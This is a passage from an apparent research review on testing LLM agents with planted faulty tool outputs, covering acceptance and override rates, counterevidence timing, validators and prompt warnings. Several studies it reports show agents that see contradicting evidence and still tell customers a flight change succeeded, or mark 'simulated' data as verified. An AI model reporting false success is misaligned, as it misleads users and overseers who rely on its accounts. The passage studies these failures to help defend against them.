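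The three levels are a real and related value, a real but unrelated value transplanted into the result, and an invented value. Acceptance did not fall at each step, though the levels seem to run from believable to absurd. Agents accepted invented values almost three times as often as transplanted ones, and all 14 models showed this order.

The layers explain the result better. A search result that gives "11" as the German chancellor fails the type check because a chancellor is a person, even though 11 is the correct answer to another question. "Teslan Fengrave" passes because it is a name. An agent that has never heard of this person cannot rule out that they took office after its training data ended, and learning about such changes is one reason to search the web. A value of the wrong type conflicts with the question itself, whereas an unknown name conflicts only with the agent's memory.

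Results for individual models make it hard to treat plausibility as a single scale, even if the levels are reordered to put "11" below "Teslan Fengrave". GPT-5.4-mini accepted 72.0% of confusable values and 21.7% of invented ones, while Qwen3-235B-Think, a reasoning model, accepted 57.7% and 36.2%. GPT-5.4-mini's acceptance rate was thus about 14 points higher for confusable values and about 14 points lower for invented ones. If faults differed only in plausibility and models only in strictness, the stricter model would accept fewer values at both levels.

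The levels also mix several properties. Invented values include both normal-looking names and obviously impossible numbers, and the 36.9% acceptance rate combines the two. Agents may have accepted the names much more often than that and the numbers much less often. Transplanted values sometimes match the type of the correct answer and sometimes don't, since the answer to another question can happen to be of the right type, such as one year in place of another.

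The design also doesn't test real values of the right type that are unrelated to the question, such as a famous footballer named as chancellor. If agents accepted footballers about as often as "Teslan Fengrave", the high rate for Olaf Scholz would be due to his link to the office, not to his being a real person. Testing type, existence and relatedness separately would show how much each matters.

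A single scale can work when the faults differ in only one respect. *When to Trust Context* (2025) alters the answer in a passage at four levels of contradiction: subtle, mild, moderate and blatant. In one example, the question asks for the year of a census, and a moderate change turns the answer from 2006 into 1966. Both are years, so the distance between them is a reasonable measure of how wrong the passage is. That measure stops working when the altered value, such as 54543, is not a possible year.

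### Traces left by rewriting

A wrapper can change a number with a line of code, but planting a false answer in a web page usually takes a language model, which may change more than the answer. The new sentence may differ in style from its neighbours. Another result or a web address may still contain the true answer. A passage edited to name Olaf Scholz as chancellor might still place him in the CDU, the party of his successor, Friedrich Merz. If an agent doubts the page because of any of these traces of the rewriting, it will look more careful than it would be with a naturally wrong page.

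The code that alters a value can also leave traces. If the shop's system always writes two decimal places and the wrapper returns 284.6, the missing zero marks the altered value.

The table lists the main remedies and whether Yang and colleagues used them for web search.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Used for web search? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove leftover true answers | Results contradict one another | Yes, in titles, excerpts and web addresses |
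| Fix one faulty value per question and level | Models face different faults | Yes, for all models and repeated runs |
| Store each edited result | The editor writes a new passage every time | Yes, so identical queries returned identical text |
| Placebo rewrite with the true value | Rewriting alone changes how far agents trust a result | Unclear |

To remove the true answers, they listed the forms each answer can take, including different ways of writing a date. The editor had up to three attempts to remove these forms from the web addresses while keeping the site's domain, and a program replaced any that remained. They then discarded any result that still contained the true answer. This procedure catches names and dates but not indirect clues such as the party in the example above.

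Fixed values matter when comparing models. If one model saw Olaf Scholz and another saw a less familiar politician, a difference in acceptance could come from the names. The surrounding text could still vary, because the agents chose their own queries and different queries can return different pages.

Removing every true answer also makes the fault more plausible, because the agent finds no disagreement within a search. Real search errors are often one bad page among several good ones, which an agent could catch by comparing the pages. The 68.0% is therefore the acceptance rate for a fault that no other search result contradicts. Yang and colleagues did build a mixed version, with the planted value in one of five results and the true answer in the other four, but they used it in an experiment on training models to resist faults.

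A placebo rewrite would show how much the editing itself contributes to agents' suspicion. The editor receives the same results and instructions, but works the true value into the text instead of a false one. The experimenter then compares runs with untouched results, rewritten true results and rewritten false results. Suppose agents warn the user in 2% of runs with untouched results, 10% with the placebo and 15% with the false value. The rewriting would then account for 8 points of the 13-point increase in warnings, and the falsehood for only 5.

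Yang and colleagues write that their no-fault condition "uses the gold answer as the target", where the gold answer is the correct one. This could mean that the editor also rewrote the correct results, which would make the condition a placebo, or only that they graded replies against the correct answer. They also call the results in this condition uncorrupted, which fits either reading. If the editor left these results unchanged, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a false value from the effect of rewriting the text.

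Even a placebo would not remove every doubt about the transplanted values, because a sentence that calls "11" the German chancellor is strange however well the editor writes it, while the same sentence with the true name reads normally. Clumsy sentences may explain some of the low acceptance at that level, and blind ratings of the text's fluency could help estimate how much.

Luo and colleagues came close to a placebo in a different way. Their document generator elaborated on one answer without being told whether it was correct, and it wrote documents for both right and wrong answers, so any stylistic habits should appear in both sets. The blinding was probably incomplete, because they kept only questions that all five tested models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and a capable generator could probably answer many of them too. It could have written less confidently about claims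 it identified as false.

### Do built faults resemble real ones?

A fault can pass all five layers and leave no traces, yet still be unlike anything that goes wrong in practice. One way to check for this is to test models on errors that nobody planted. Sun and colleagues did this after their broken calculator experiment, using ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows household instructions such as placing a cooked apple in the sink. The robot relied on an object detector, which names the things in a camera image, and an action planner, which suggests the next movement. Both tools made mistakes without anyone planting them.

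The researchers collected 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs. They showed GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro the image, the state of the task and the tool's output, and asked them to accept or reject the output. A planner output counted as wrong if the action failed in the simulator. A detector output counted as wrong only if the mistake involved an object that the task needed, so missing a loaf of bread did not count if the robot was looking for a tomato.

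Sun and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's alarms that were justified with the share of real errors it caught. The best scores, out of 100, were 65 for the planner and 69 for the detector. These are unimpressive because a model that rejects every output would score 67 if half of the outputs were wrong.

Detector errors were easier for the models to judge when an image contained more mistakes. The models also rejected many acceptable outputs, and their accuracy was extremely low when the detector had made no mistakes. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to tell harmful mistakes from tolerable ones. A test that contains only faulty outputs would not reveal this weakness.

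On the calculator, Gemini-1.5 had judged at least 89% of the outputs correctly. The contrast suggests that natural errors are harder to detect than built ones, but the two tests differ in too many ways to prove it. The robot task required the models to interpret images, and it was scored differently. Natural errors can also be unfair to the model. For example, the simulator sometimes prevents the robot from putting an object on a surface it treats as cluttered, even when the image shows enough space.

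Software testers have faced a similar question about whether artificial bugs resemble real ones closely enough. They often judge a test suite by how many mutants it catches. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small artificial bug, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. Critics object that real bugs are rarely so simple. In 2014, René Just and colleagues examined this objection using 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after allowing for how much of the code each suite ran. But some real bugs had no counterpart among the usual mutants.

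The equivalent evidence for agents would be that models which accept more built faults also accept more natural ones. That would justify using built faults to compare models. However, an acceptance rate of 68.0% still could not be used to predict how often agents pass on errors from real searches, because that also depends on how often such errors occur and what they look like.

Another approach is to copy the faults from real incidents. Panthi and Abdelfattah started from a published classification of silent failures in a working agent system. In one of those failures, the system stored a web server's error page, later read it as content, and produced a confident but fabricated analysis. An author who had not seen the rules their monitor used wrote eight fault types from the classification, so the faults could not be designed to suit the monitor. The researchers still chose where the faults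 occurred and how often.

They also ran the monitor on recorded real responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of the responses held out for testing. About three quarters of the flags concerned an unexpected or missing field, and only about 1% concerned a non-positive number or a broken relation between numbers. Some flags were genuine silent faults, such as an error message inside a response marked as successful. The monitor finds only the kinds of fault its rules cover, so these proportions don't show what real silent faults are like in general. For example, it would miss a wrong name in a well-formed record.

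### Which faults a simple validator would catch

A system that checks its tool results would mark some planted faults before they reached the agent. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor shows roughly which ones. It runs without a language model, using fixed rules learned from clean results, and it adds warnings without blocking anything. It flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in an existing benchmark. An earlier version that checked only the schema caught 55% and raised false alarms on 18% of clean results, so learning rules from the tool's normal behaviour helped a great deal.

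Detection fell to about 46% on the faults copied from real incidents. In the first of two sets of runs, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values but only 6 of 27 that corrupted content inside plausible text. It caught 8 of 10 faults that moved values into the wrong fields, 1 of 9 that substituted a different reference number, and none of the 8 that cut a result short.

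For order 1047, two rules, that the total must be positive and that it must equal the sum of the items, would catch totals of −248.60, 2,486.00 and 284.60. They would miss a missing item if the total had been reduced to match, or a blue phone case in place of a black one.

Rules and agents tend to miss different faults. A rule can catch a total that is 4% too high as easily as one that is ten times too high, while many agents accept small numerical errors. But a rule that checks only whether a value is text would accept "11" as the name of a chancellor, whereas agents rejected such transplanted values in about seven of eight exposed runs.

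An experimenter can therefore run every planted fault through a simple validator and report two acceptance rates, one for faults the validator catches and one for faults it misses. The rate for caught faults matters to anyone who connects an agent directly to its tools, while the rate for missed faults is more informative for a system that checks its tool results.

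## Whether the agent could have known the value was wrong

Accepting a wrong value is a mistake only if the agent could have caught it. Suppose the lookup for order 1047 returned only a wrong total, 284.60, every time. Any agent would give the customer that total, and so would a careful human employee. The 100% acceptance rate would show only that the lookup was broken.

An agent has three ways to catch a wrong value. It may know something that rules the value out, such as what a phone case usually costs. Another part of the same output may contradict the value, as the two item prices do in the example. Or the agent may be able to find a contradiction by making another call, such as one that looks up the customer's payment record.

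A model that is good at one kind of check can be poor at another. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 238 simulated tasks, each with one conflict that the agent should notice before acting. In some tasks the user states something that contradicts common knowledge, such as that sushi comes from Korea, and asks for an import tariff on that basis. In others the user's name does not match the customer database, or an old contact record contradicts a newer one. Gemini-3-flash-preview correctly handled 7.0% of the common-knowledge tasks and 79.7% of the tasks with outdated records. MiniMax-M3 correctly handled 67.6% of the common-knowledge tasks but 38.0% of those with a mismatched name. The false statement often came from the user rather than a tool, so these are not acceptance rates for tool faults. Still, results this uneven are a good reason to measure each kind of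 check separately.

### What the agent already knows

In the study by Yang and colleagues, the override rate is the acceptance rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet after reading altered search results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space but never orbited.

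The table gives averages over the 14 models for the more believable faults: confusable search answers, replaced headline claims and the smaller numerical errors.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Acceptance rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In web search, the models accepted 56.4% of the false answers even on questions they could answer themselves. If they knew the answers to 54.7% of the questions and accepted 68.0% of the false answers overall, they must have accepted roughly 82% on the questions they could not answer. This assumes that false answers reached the agent equally often in both groups. By this estimate, knowing the answer lowered acceptance by roughly 25 points, which is only weak protection.

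The two rates for the code executor are close because the models could solve most of the problems unaided, so both rates cover nearly the same problems. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of them alone and still accepted 60.2% of the faulty results on problems it could solve. The acceptance rate overstates the models' failure more for the sub-agent, because a third of the documents were papers published after the models' training data ended, and the models had little knowledge against which to check false summaries of them. They accepted 55.4% of the false claims about those papers, compared with 24.0% for well-known older papers.

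Models accepted confusable search answers 17 percentage points more often for fast-changing facts than for facts that never change, but the override rate was nearly the same for both, at 56.1% and 53.9%. The difference in acceptance therefore comes almost entirely from questions that the models could not answer unaided.

Knowing the answer helped the models most against the strangest values. On questions they could answer, the models accepted 6.6% of the transplanted values, about half the rate for all questions. They accepted 26.8% of the invented values, about 10 points below the rate for all questions.

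Frontier models had lower override rates. On Yang and colleagues' 90 search questions, the rate was 33.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 34.9% for Grok 4.6, 36.5% for GPT-5.4 and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 56.4% above, because each model answered each question only once without the tool, so a single lucky guess counted as knowledge. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

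### What the override rate cannot separate

Asking three times reduces the influence of lucky guesses but does not remove it. In the multiple-choice test on long texts, agents accepted 94.7% of the planted answers, and the override rate was 91.9%. Without the tool, however, the models had not been given the text, and they gave the right answer only 40.3% of the time. A model that guesses at random among four options gets at least two of three answers right on about 16% of questions, so many of the answers these models "knew" were probably guesses. It is sensible to give up a guess when a report contradicts it.

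A more basic objection is that the override rate covers only the questions on which the model's memory was right, and the agent cannot tell in advance which those are. Six of the models answered 94.2% of the factual questions correctly with a working search tool, while the full set of models answered 54.7% correctly from memory. An agent that always accepted the search results would do much better than one that always relied on its memory, yet its override rate would be 100%. A low override rate is good only if the agent still accepts correct results.

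*ClashEval* (2024), an earlier test, gave models a question along with a document. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document in 31.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 60.8%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time. A model can therefore get better at resisting false information without getting worse at using correct information.

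An experimenter can also record the agent's own judgment of a case before giving it a false finding. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents first wrote their own assessment of a medical image and then received a falsified finding about it. One agent wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal curve. After reading a false claim attributed to a radiologist, it reported that the curve was lost and that it agreed with the radiologist. Because the agent had described the relevant detail correctly, its first assessment is unlikely to have been a lucky guess.

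### What counts as counterevidence

For the other two ways of catching a fault, the experimenter has to decide what would have been enough to expose it. Counterevidence is information the agent can see that is enough to contradict the faulty value. *SSCBench* (He et al.) sets five conditions for it. The table pairs each condition with evidence about order 1047 that fails it.

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence that fails |
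|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative on this fact as the faulty output | The customer's guess that the order cost about 250 |
| Entity | It concerns the same thing | The total of the customer's previous order |
| Scope | It concerns the same state or request | The basket total before the customer added the phone case |
| Independence | The experimenter has not altered it to agree with the fault | A payment record that the wrapper has also changed to 284.60 |
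| Sufficiency | It contradicts the value, given what the agent knows about the task and its tools | The two item prices, if the total might include delivery |

The two prices in the order example add up to 248.60, but the other 36.00 of the 284.60 total could be a delivery charge. The example therefore meets the sufficiency condition only if the agent can see from the shop's rules or the tool's description that the total covers the items alone. Without that information, an agent that reports 284.60 has read the record reasonably. He and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an order price that differs from the current catalogue price, since nothing requires the two to match.

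They also included a case only if an agent could find the counterevidence before it first used the affected fact. To show this, they had to produce an actual continuation of the conversation in which the counterevidence appeared in time, using only the tools, permissions and information that the agent would have. They took candidates in a fixed order from a pool of 602 until each of four faults had 30 cases. Lyu and colleagues applied a similar rule by hand when they cut more than 1,000 generated tasks to 238, keeping only tasks whose evidence the agent could reach.

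Five models took the test: DeepSeek-flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model faced a fault only on tasks it had already solved with working tools. The first three models ran each case up to three times and the other two ran it once, for 1,191 runs in total. The fault reached the agent in 1,189 of them. The main results use only the first run of each case.

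| Fault | Where the counterevidence is | Runs that accepted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | Same output, in the outbound flight's date | 149 of 149 (100%) |
| Wrong payment category | Same output, in the payment identifier | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| Different option for an ordered item | The shop's product record | 47 of 58 (81%) |
| False report that a flight change succeeded | A fresh look at the booking | 101 of 141 (72%) |

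### Evidence the agent has already seen

The fault that agents accepted most often was a return date earlier than the outbound flight in the same record. They accepted it in all 149 runs. They could have caught the error without another call or any special knowledge, because a traveller cannot return before leaving. Probably nothing led them to compare the dates, since an agent can copy one date into its next message or call without looking at the other.

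The wrong payment category was harder to refute, because the agent had to know how the identifier relates to the category, yet agents accepted it less often (59% against 100%). Having the evidence in the same output therefore does not make a fault easy to catch, and the location of the evidence cannot explain the difference between the two rates. Agents may notice one contradiction more readily than the other.

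Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, looked for signs that a model registers a contradiction at all, whatever it then does. They replayed tasks from a simulated shop and replaced the payment identifier in an order record with a well-formed one that did not belong to the customer. They then calculated how surprising Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found the text of the record:

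S = −(1/n) × log P(text given context)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and P is the probability that the model assigns to the text. They calculated S₀ with only the tool's schema as context and S₁ with the whole conversation as well, then took the difference, G = S₁ − S₀. The conversation usually makes a record easier to predict, so G was negative for all 53 correct records. A contradiction between the record and the conversation should raise G.

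G rose in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier had already appeared in the conversation. It rose in none of the six cases where nobody had yet looked up the customer's details. When the order status was false, which often took reasoning about the shop's rules to detect, G rose in 26 of 46 cases, close to chance. G therefore rose reliably when two written values conflicted, but not when the model had to infer the conflict.

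Registering the clash did not change what the model did. In 16 of the cases with a false identifier, the model's next step was still somewhat uncertain when it had the correct record, and the false identifier never changed which step was most likely. These results come from one small model in conversations that the researchers replayed for it, so larger agents may respond differently.

The evidence can also be an image. *ToolGate* (2026) gave a model a picture that contained a certain object, along with text in place of an object detector's output. When the text reported that the detector had found the object, the model was almost certain that the object was visible. When the text reported that the detector had found nothing, the model's probability of answering that the object was visible fell to 0.142, although the picture was the same.

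Agents also overlook visible evidence of errors that nobody planted. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

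Seven out of 68 is not an estimate of how often agents use counterevidence, because the sample contains only failures, and agents that used the evidence well would often have succeeded and been left out. Most of the errors were also the agents' own bad decisions or inventions, not wrong tool outputs, and no person checked a sample of the labels. The study does show that, even outside artificial tests, a contradiction in an agent's input can have no effect.

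### Evidence that takes another call

When the agent has to fetch the counterevidence, the order of events matters. In one run an agent may check a value and then use it, and in another it may use the value first and check later. He and colleagues mark four points in each run:

- T_F is the step at which the faulty value reaches the agent.
- T_E is the earliest step by which the agent has seen all the counterevidence it needs. It is infinite if that never happens.
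- T_S is the first use after the fault, meaning the agent's first message or call that depends on the affected fact, whether it uses the true value or the faulty one.
- T_U is the first step at which the agent treats the faulty value as true.

Counterevidence is in time if T_E comes before T_S, late if T_E comes after T_S, and absent if T_E is infinite. A call that only looks up the fact does not count as a use, so agents are not penalised for checking first. T_S is defined for agents that reject the fault as well as for those that accept it, so the two groups can be compared.

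Timing matters in a false report of success, where the tool confirms a flight change that the wrapper has blocked. One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then opens the booking and finds the old flight still there. Another agent opens the booking first, sees the old flight, and tells the customer that the flight has changed anyway. Both runs count as acceptance, but only the second agent had seen evidence that its statement was false when it made the statement.

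He and colleagues report the share of each model's runs in each timing group. Converted to counts, those shares come to 57 runs in which the counterevidence arrived in time, 27 in which it arrived late and 57 in which the agent never saw it. Among the 101 runs in which the agent accepted the fault, the counts are 17, 27 and 57.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Accepted the fault | Acceptance rate |
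|---|---|---|---|
| Before first using the reported success | 57 | 17 | 30% |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| Never | 57 | 57 | 100% |
| All runs | 141 | 101 | 72% |

Agents that saw the contradiction in time accepted the fault in about 30% of runs, less than half the overall rate of 72%. The other 84 acceptances came from agents that had not yet looked at the booking. These agents had little basis for reporting that the change had failed, so an acceptance rate of 100% among them was almost inevitable. The overall rate therefore depends mainly on how often agents check the booking before reporting the result, and much less on how often they ignore a contradiction they have seen.

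The 30% figure combines models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-Luna checked the booking in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the fault in one. DeepSeek-flash checked in time in 25 of 30 runs and accepted the fault in at least 13 of those 25, so it often saw the old flight and still reported the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the fault in all 30 runs but never looked at the booking again, so its runs don't show how it would respond to a contradiction. GPT-5.6-Terra also accepted every fault, but it had seen the evidence in time in only two of its 25 runs.

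The item-option fault shows a similar pattern with a smaller gap. Agents accepted the wrong option in 15 of 25 runs where the counterevidence arrived in time, and in 32 of 33 where it came late. Under a stricter rule for including cases, these figures become 6 of 13 and 16 of 16.

The agents decide whether to look, so the comparison between timing groups is not an experiment. A model that checks its work may also be better at dealing with contradictions. Chance also affects the grouping, since in 11 of 89 sets of repeated runs, the same model on the same case fell into different timing groups.

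He and colleagues ran two paired checks that come closer to showing cause. In one, they removed a small interface cue that prompted agents to re-read the booking after a change, while keeping the fault and the models the same. The number of runs in which the agent saw the counterevidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and acceptance rose from 76 of 115 (66%) to all 115.

In the other check, they altered the stored record to agree with the fault. Acceptance of the false success rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56, and acceptance of the wrong item option rose from 22 of 25 to all 25. The agents that had resisted these faults did so because the record contradicted the faults, not because they were generally suspicious.

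What agents do after their first mistake also depends on when they see the evidence. Of the 27 that found the unchanged booking only after telling the customer it had been changed, 26 no longer stood by the claim at the end of the run. Of the 17 that had seen the unchanged booking before making the claim, 14 still stood by it at the end. Changing the account later does not undo the harm, though, if the agent has already sent a refund based on a wrong total.

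Whether an agent that never checks is at fault depends partly on how much work checking adds and how much harm an error would do. According to the tool's description, "success" means the change went through, and re-reading every record after every update adds a call each time. For a flight booking, one extra call is a small burden compared with a traveller turning up for the wrong flight. For thousands of minor updates, trusting the tool may be the better policy. The same acceptance rate can therefore reflect a reasonable shortcut in one setting and carelessness in another. To claim that agents ignore evidence, an experimenter needs the acceptance rate from runs in which the agents had seen that evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no such runs with the false report of success.

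## How the fault is delivered and what the agent is asked to do

An agent that could catch a wrong value may still accept it, depending on how the value arrives and what the agent has been told to do.

### The same value through three channels

Yang and colleagues presented the same kinds of faulty material to six models in three ways. In one condition the agent called the tool and read the faulty output as its result. In another, the material was part of the user's message, after a phrase such as "Here's what I found online:". In the last, it stood under a header reading "Context:", which is how many systems insert retrieved documents into a prompt. These are the mean acceptance rates:

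| Material | Tool result | User's message | Context header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The channel that delivered the fault made little difference for summaries and a modest difference for search results. For arithmetic, agents almost never accepted a faulty number unless it came from the tool. GPT-5.4-nano accepted 60.4% of the faulty numbers from the executor and 1.0% of those in the user's message.

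The conditions differed in more than the channel, so this does not show that models trust tools and distrust users. With the executor, the agent had instructions to use the tool, wrote a program and read what the program printed. In the other conditions it had no executor, only an expression with a number beside it. For the search version of these conditions, Yang and colleagues used the system prompt from their no-tool test. If they did the same for arithmetic, the prompt also told the model to solve the problem itself. A model that works out the answer will see that the number beside it is wrong, but it has less reason to do the calculation after handing the work to a program.

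The models used the numbers in the prompt. When the number was correct, their accuracy was about 3 points below the 99.8% they reached with a working executor. With no number, the same six models averaged about 86%. They also apparently rejected the wrong numbers, which suggests that they were checking.

Search shows no similar drop, probably because a model can recompute a product but can only check a search result, such as who the German chancellor is, against its memory, whichever channel the result comes through. The rise under the context header comes mostly from Gemma-4-31B (66.0% to 85.6%) and GPT-5.4-mini (72.0% to 86.1%). The header may not have caused the rise, because the agents with a search tool wrote their own queries and could search again, while the other conditions supplied one fixed set of five results.

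A model may still accept a wrong number when it appears in the prompt instead of a tool result. Sun and colleagues also pasted the broken calculator's result into the question, and the models often copied it. Those models were older, and the prompt told them to refer to the result.

On these arithmetic problems, models almost never accepted faulty numbers pasted into the prompt, but the same models accepted two in five when the numbers came from a tool. Pasting a faulty value into a prompt takes less work than building a working tool with a wrapper around it, but an experimenter who did so here would have missed how often models accept faulty tool results.

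### Faults that repeat and faults that fire once

Whether repeating a call is a useful check depends on whether the fault persists. If the shop's lookup returns 284.60 every time, an agent that calls it twice sees the same total and may take that as confirmation. If the lookup returns 284.60 once and 248.60 afterwards, a second call exposes the problem.

In Yang and colleagues' main tests, the faults occur on every call to all three tools. Nearly every model ran more code when the executor was faulty than when it worked, so some may have suspected a problem, though rerunning the code could not reveal it.

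If a fault fires only once, the experimenter also has to choose when. Kraishan's fault could fire from step T/2 (rounded down) onwards, where T is the number of user turns in the task. In practice it fired early, at a median of step 3, while the benchmark's own solutions took a median of seven calls. Silent faults and timeouts fired at a median of step 2, but missing tools and renamed parameters fired at a median of step 5 because they had to wait for the agent to call a particular tool. Only the timeouts match the silent faults in timing, and Kraishan treats that pair as the cleanest comparison of loud and silent faults. An early fault leaves the agent with few earlier results to compare it with but more time to run into a contradiction later. Kraishan did not vary the timing deliberately, so the size of either effect is unknown.

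*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varies how long a fault lasts. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that chain several simulated tools, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults. A fault is either loud or silent, and it affects either the first call only or every call. Many tasks offer more than one tool for the same step. The software attaches the fault to whichever tool the agent calls first and leaves the others working, so the agent cannot avoid the fault by luck. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, switches to a working alternative, or stops and reports the problem when no alternative exists.

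The table gives the average recovery rate of nine models in exposed runs where the prompt warned them about tool failures. The silent rates are calculated from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report between loud and silent faults.

| | Fault on first call only | Fault on every call |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Making the fault permanent lowered recovery by 43 points when it was loud and by 10 points when it was silent. The drop was smaller for silent faults partly because recovery from them was already so low. An agent that notices nothing wrong also has no reason to retry, and without a retry it doesn't benefit from a fault being temporary. When the prompt gave no warning, persistence hardly mattered for silent faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from 12.4% of those that affected only the first call and 12.0% of the permanent ones.

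Zhu and colleagues had a language model write these faults, with instructions to make each error obvious to anyone who read it. Examples include a negative price, a record updated before its creation date, and Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing. The low recovery rates on such obvious errors are a poor sign for agents, but they don't show how persistence affects recovery from a believable fault, such as a total of 284.60.

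### Keeping every other result the same

A fault can lead the agent to take different steps and so get different tool results. If the agent then fails, the experimenter has to know whether the fault or some other change in the tools' output was responsible. *AgentCheck* therefore records a clean run, storing each tool response with the tool's name, the arguments and the call number. It then restarts the agent and replays the stored responses, replacing exactly one with a faulty version. Any call without a stored response goes to the real tool. A developer can add a fix and run the agent a third time with the same fault in the same place.

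The replay rules out changes in the tools as an explanation, but not the model's own randomness. That randomness seems to have had little effect here, since repeating 36 of the 120 test scenarios gave the same passes and failures.

The fault applies only to one numbered call, so repeating the call avoids it. This affects which fixes appear to work. On the weakest of five agent configurations, which used a Llama model, an automatic retry raised the pass rate for timeouts from 30% to 100%. A retry could not have recovered the data if the tool had been permanently down. When the tool returned out-of-date information, the agent passed only 3 or 4 scenarios in 10 whichever fix the developers tried, probably because a stale value doesn't trigger a retry.

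Across the five configurations, agents passed 92% of the scenarios with errors, timeouts, denied permissions or changed schemas, but 47.5% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one stale-data scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned 1.21 billion from the 2011 census. Three of the five configurations presented that figure as current, although the result included the year. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

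### Answering with a tool and judging its output

Sun and colleagues gave their models two different jobs with the same broken calculator. In the first, the model had to answer the equation with the calculator's result in front of it. In the second, it only had to accept or reject the result. These are the accuracy figures when the prompt did not mention possible errors or ask for step-by-step reasoning:

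| Model | Right answer despite a wrong result | Right decision to accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 92% |
| Command-R | 16% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 83% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 84% | 92% |

The two columns have different baselines. Every calculator result in the answering task was wrong, so a model that copied them all would score zero. In the judging task, half of the results were right, so a model that accepted them all would score 50%. Command-R's 62% is not far above that.

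Even so, the tasks measure different abilities. A model can reject a result for a single reason, such as a wrong sign or last digit, and the question already suggests that the result may be wrong. To answer correctly, it must suspect an error unprompted, decide against the tool and work out the true value. Sun and colleagues found that models could often identify a wrong result without producing the right answer, even on equations they could solve without a calculator.

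The support agent's task is to answer the customer, and nobody asks it to accept or reject each lookup first. A high score on the judging task would therefore overstate how often an agent catches faults in ordinary work, though it is useful to someone building a separate checking step.

### Warnings and instructions to check

An experimenter can make an agent more suspicious by changing a sentence or two of its prompt. Sun and colleagues added a warning that the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers and a request to verify its output. On the answering task, accuracy rose from 23% to 53% for GPT-3.5 and from 57% to 76% for Command-R+. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 gained 6 points each, and Command-R lost 2. On the judging task, the gains were only 2 to 7 points.

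They also tried two cues with more information. One was a confidence score, calculated by comparing the faulty answer with the true one. The other was a checklist matched to the planted faults, covering the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and the remaining digits. Neither consistently beat the plain disclaimer, even though both gave information that a real calculator would not. In the judging task, the cues also made the smaller models reject many correct results, so a test of warnings also needs runs with a working tool.

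Yang and colleagues included such runs when they tested three instructions:

- Compare: check the central claim against your own knowledge and the task's constraints, and base the answer on that comparison.
- Verify: if a result conflicts with your knowledge or the task, make one substantially different follow-up call to look for counterevidence.
- Disclose: if the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user about the competing claims and explain which one you use.

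This is the wording for search and summaries, in paraphrase. The table gives the mean acceptance rates of six models.

| Faulty material | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor output | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

The compare instruction lowered acceptance most for search and summaries, but it also lowered accuracy when the tools were right, by about 3 points for search and 4 for summaries. Yang and colleagues prefer the verify instruction because it caused almost no such drop in accuracy. The disclose instruction barely changed acceptance, but its main purpose is to make agents report conflicts.

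Individual results differ widely from the averages. The verify instruction halved GPT-5.4-nano's acceptance of faulty code output, from 60.4% to 31.3%, but did not reduce its acceptance of false search results. The disclose instruction raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's acceptance of false summaries from 49.9% to 61.5%.

The persistent faults probably made the verify instruction look less effective than it is. An agent that followed it and searched again got more results with the same false answer, and an agent that asked for another summary got the same text. The instruction might help much more if the fault occurred only once or the agent had an accurate second source.

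Instructions can also change which runs count. Acceptance rates for search cover only runs in which the model saw the false answer, and the compare instruction changed how often models searched. With that instruction, Qwen3-30B saw the false answer on 204 of 418 questions (49%), compared with about 90% without it. Its accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, probably because it answered from memory more often.

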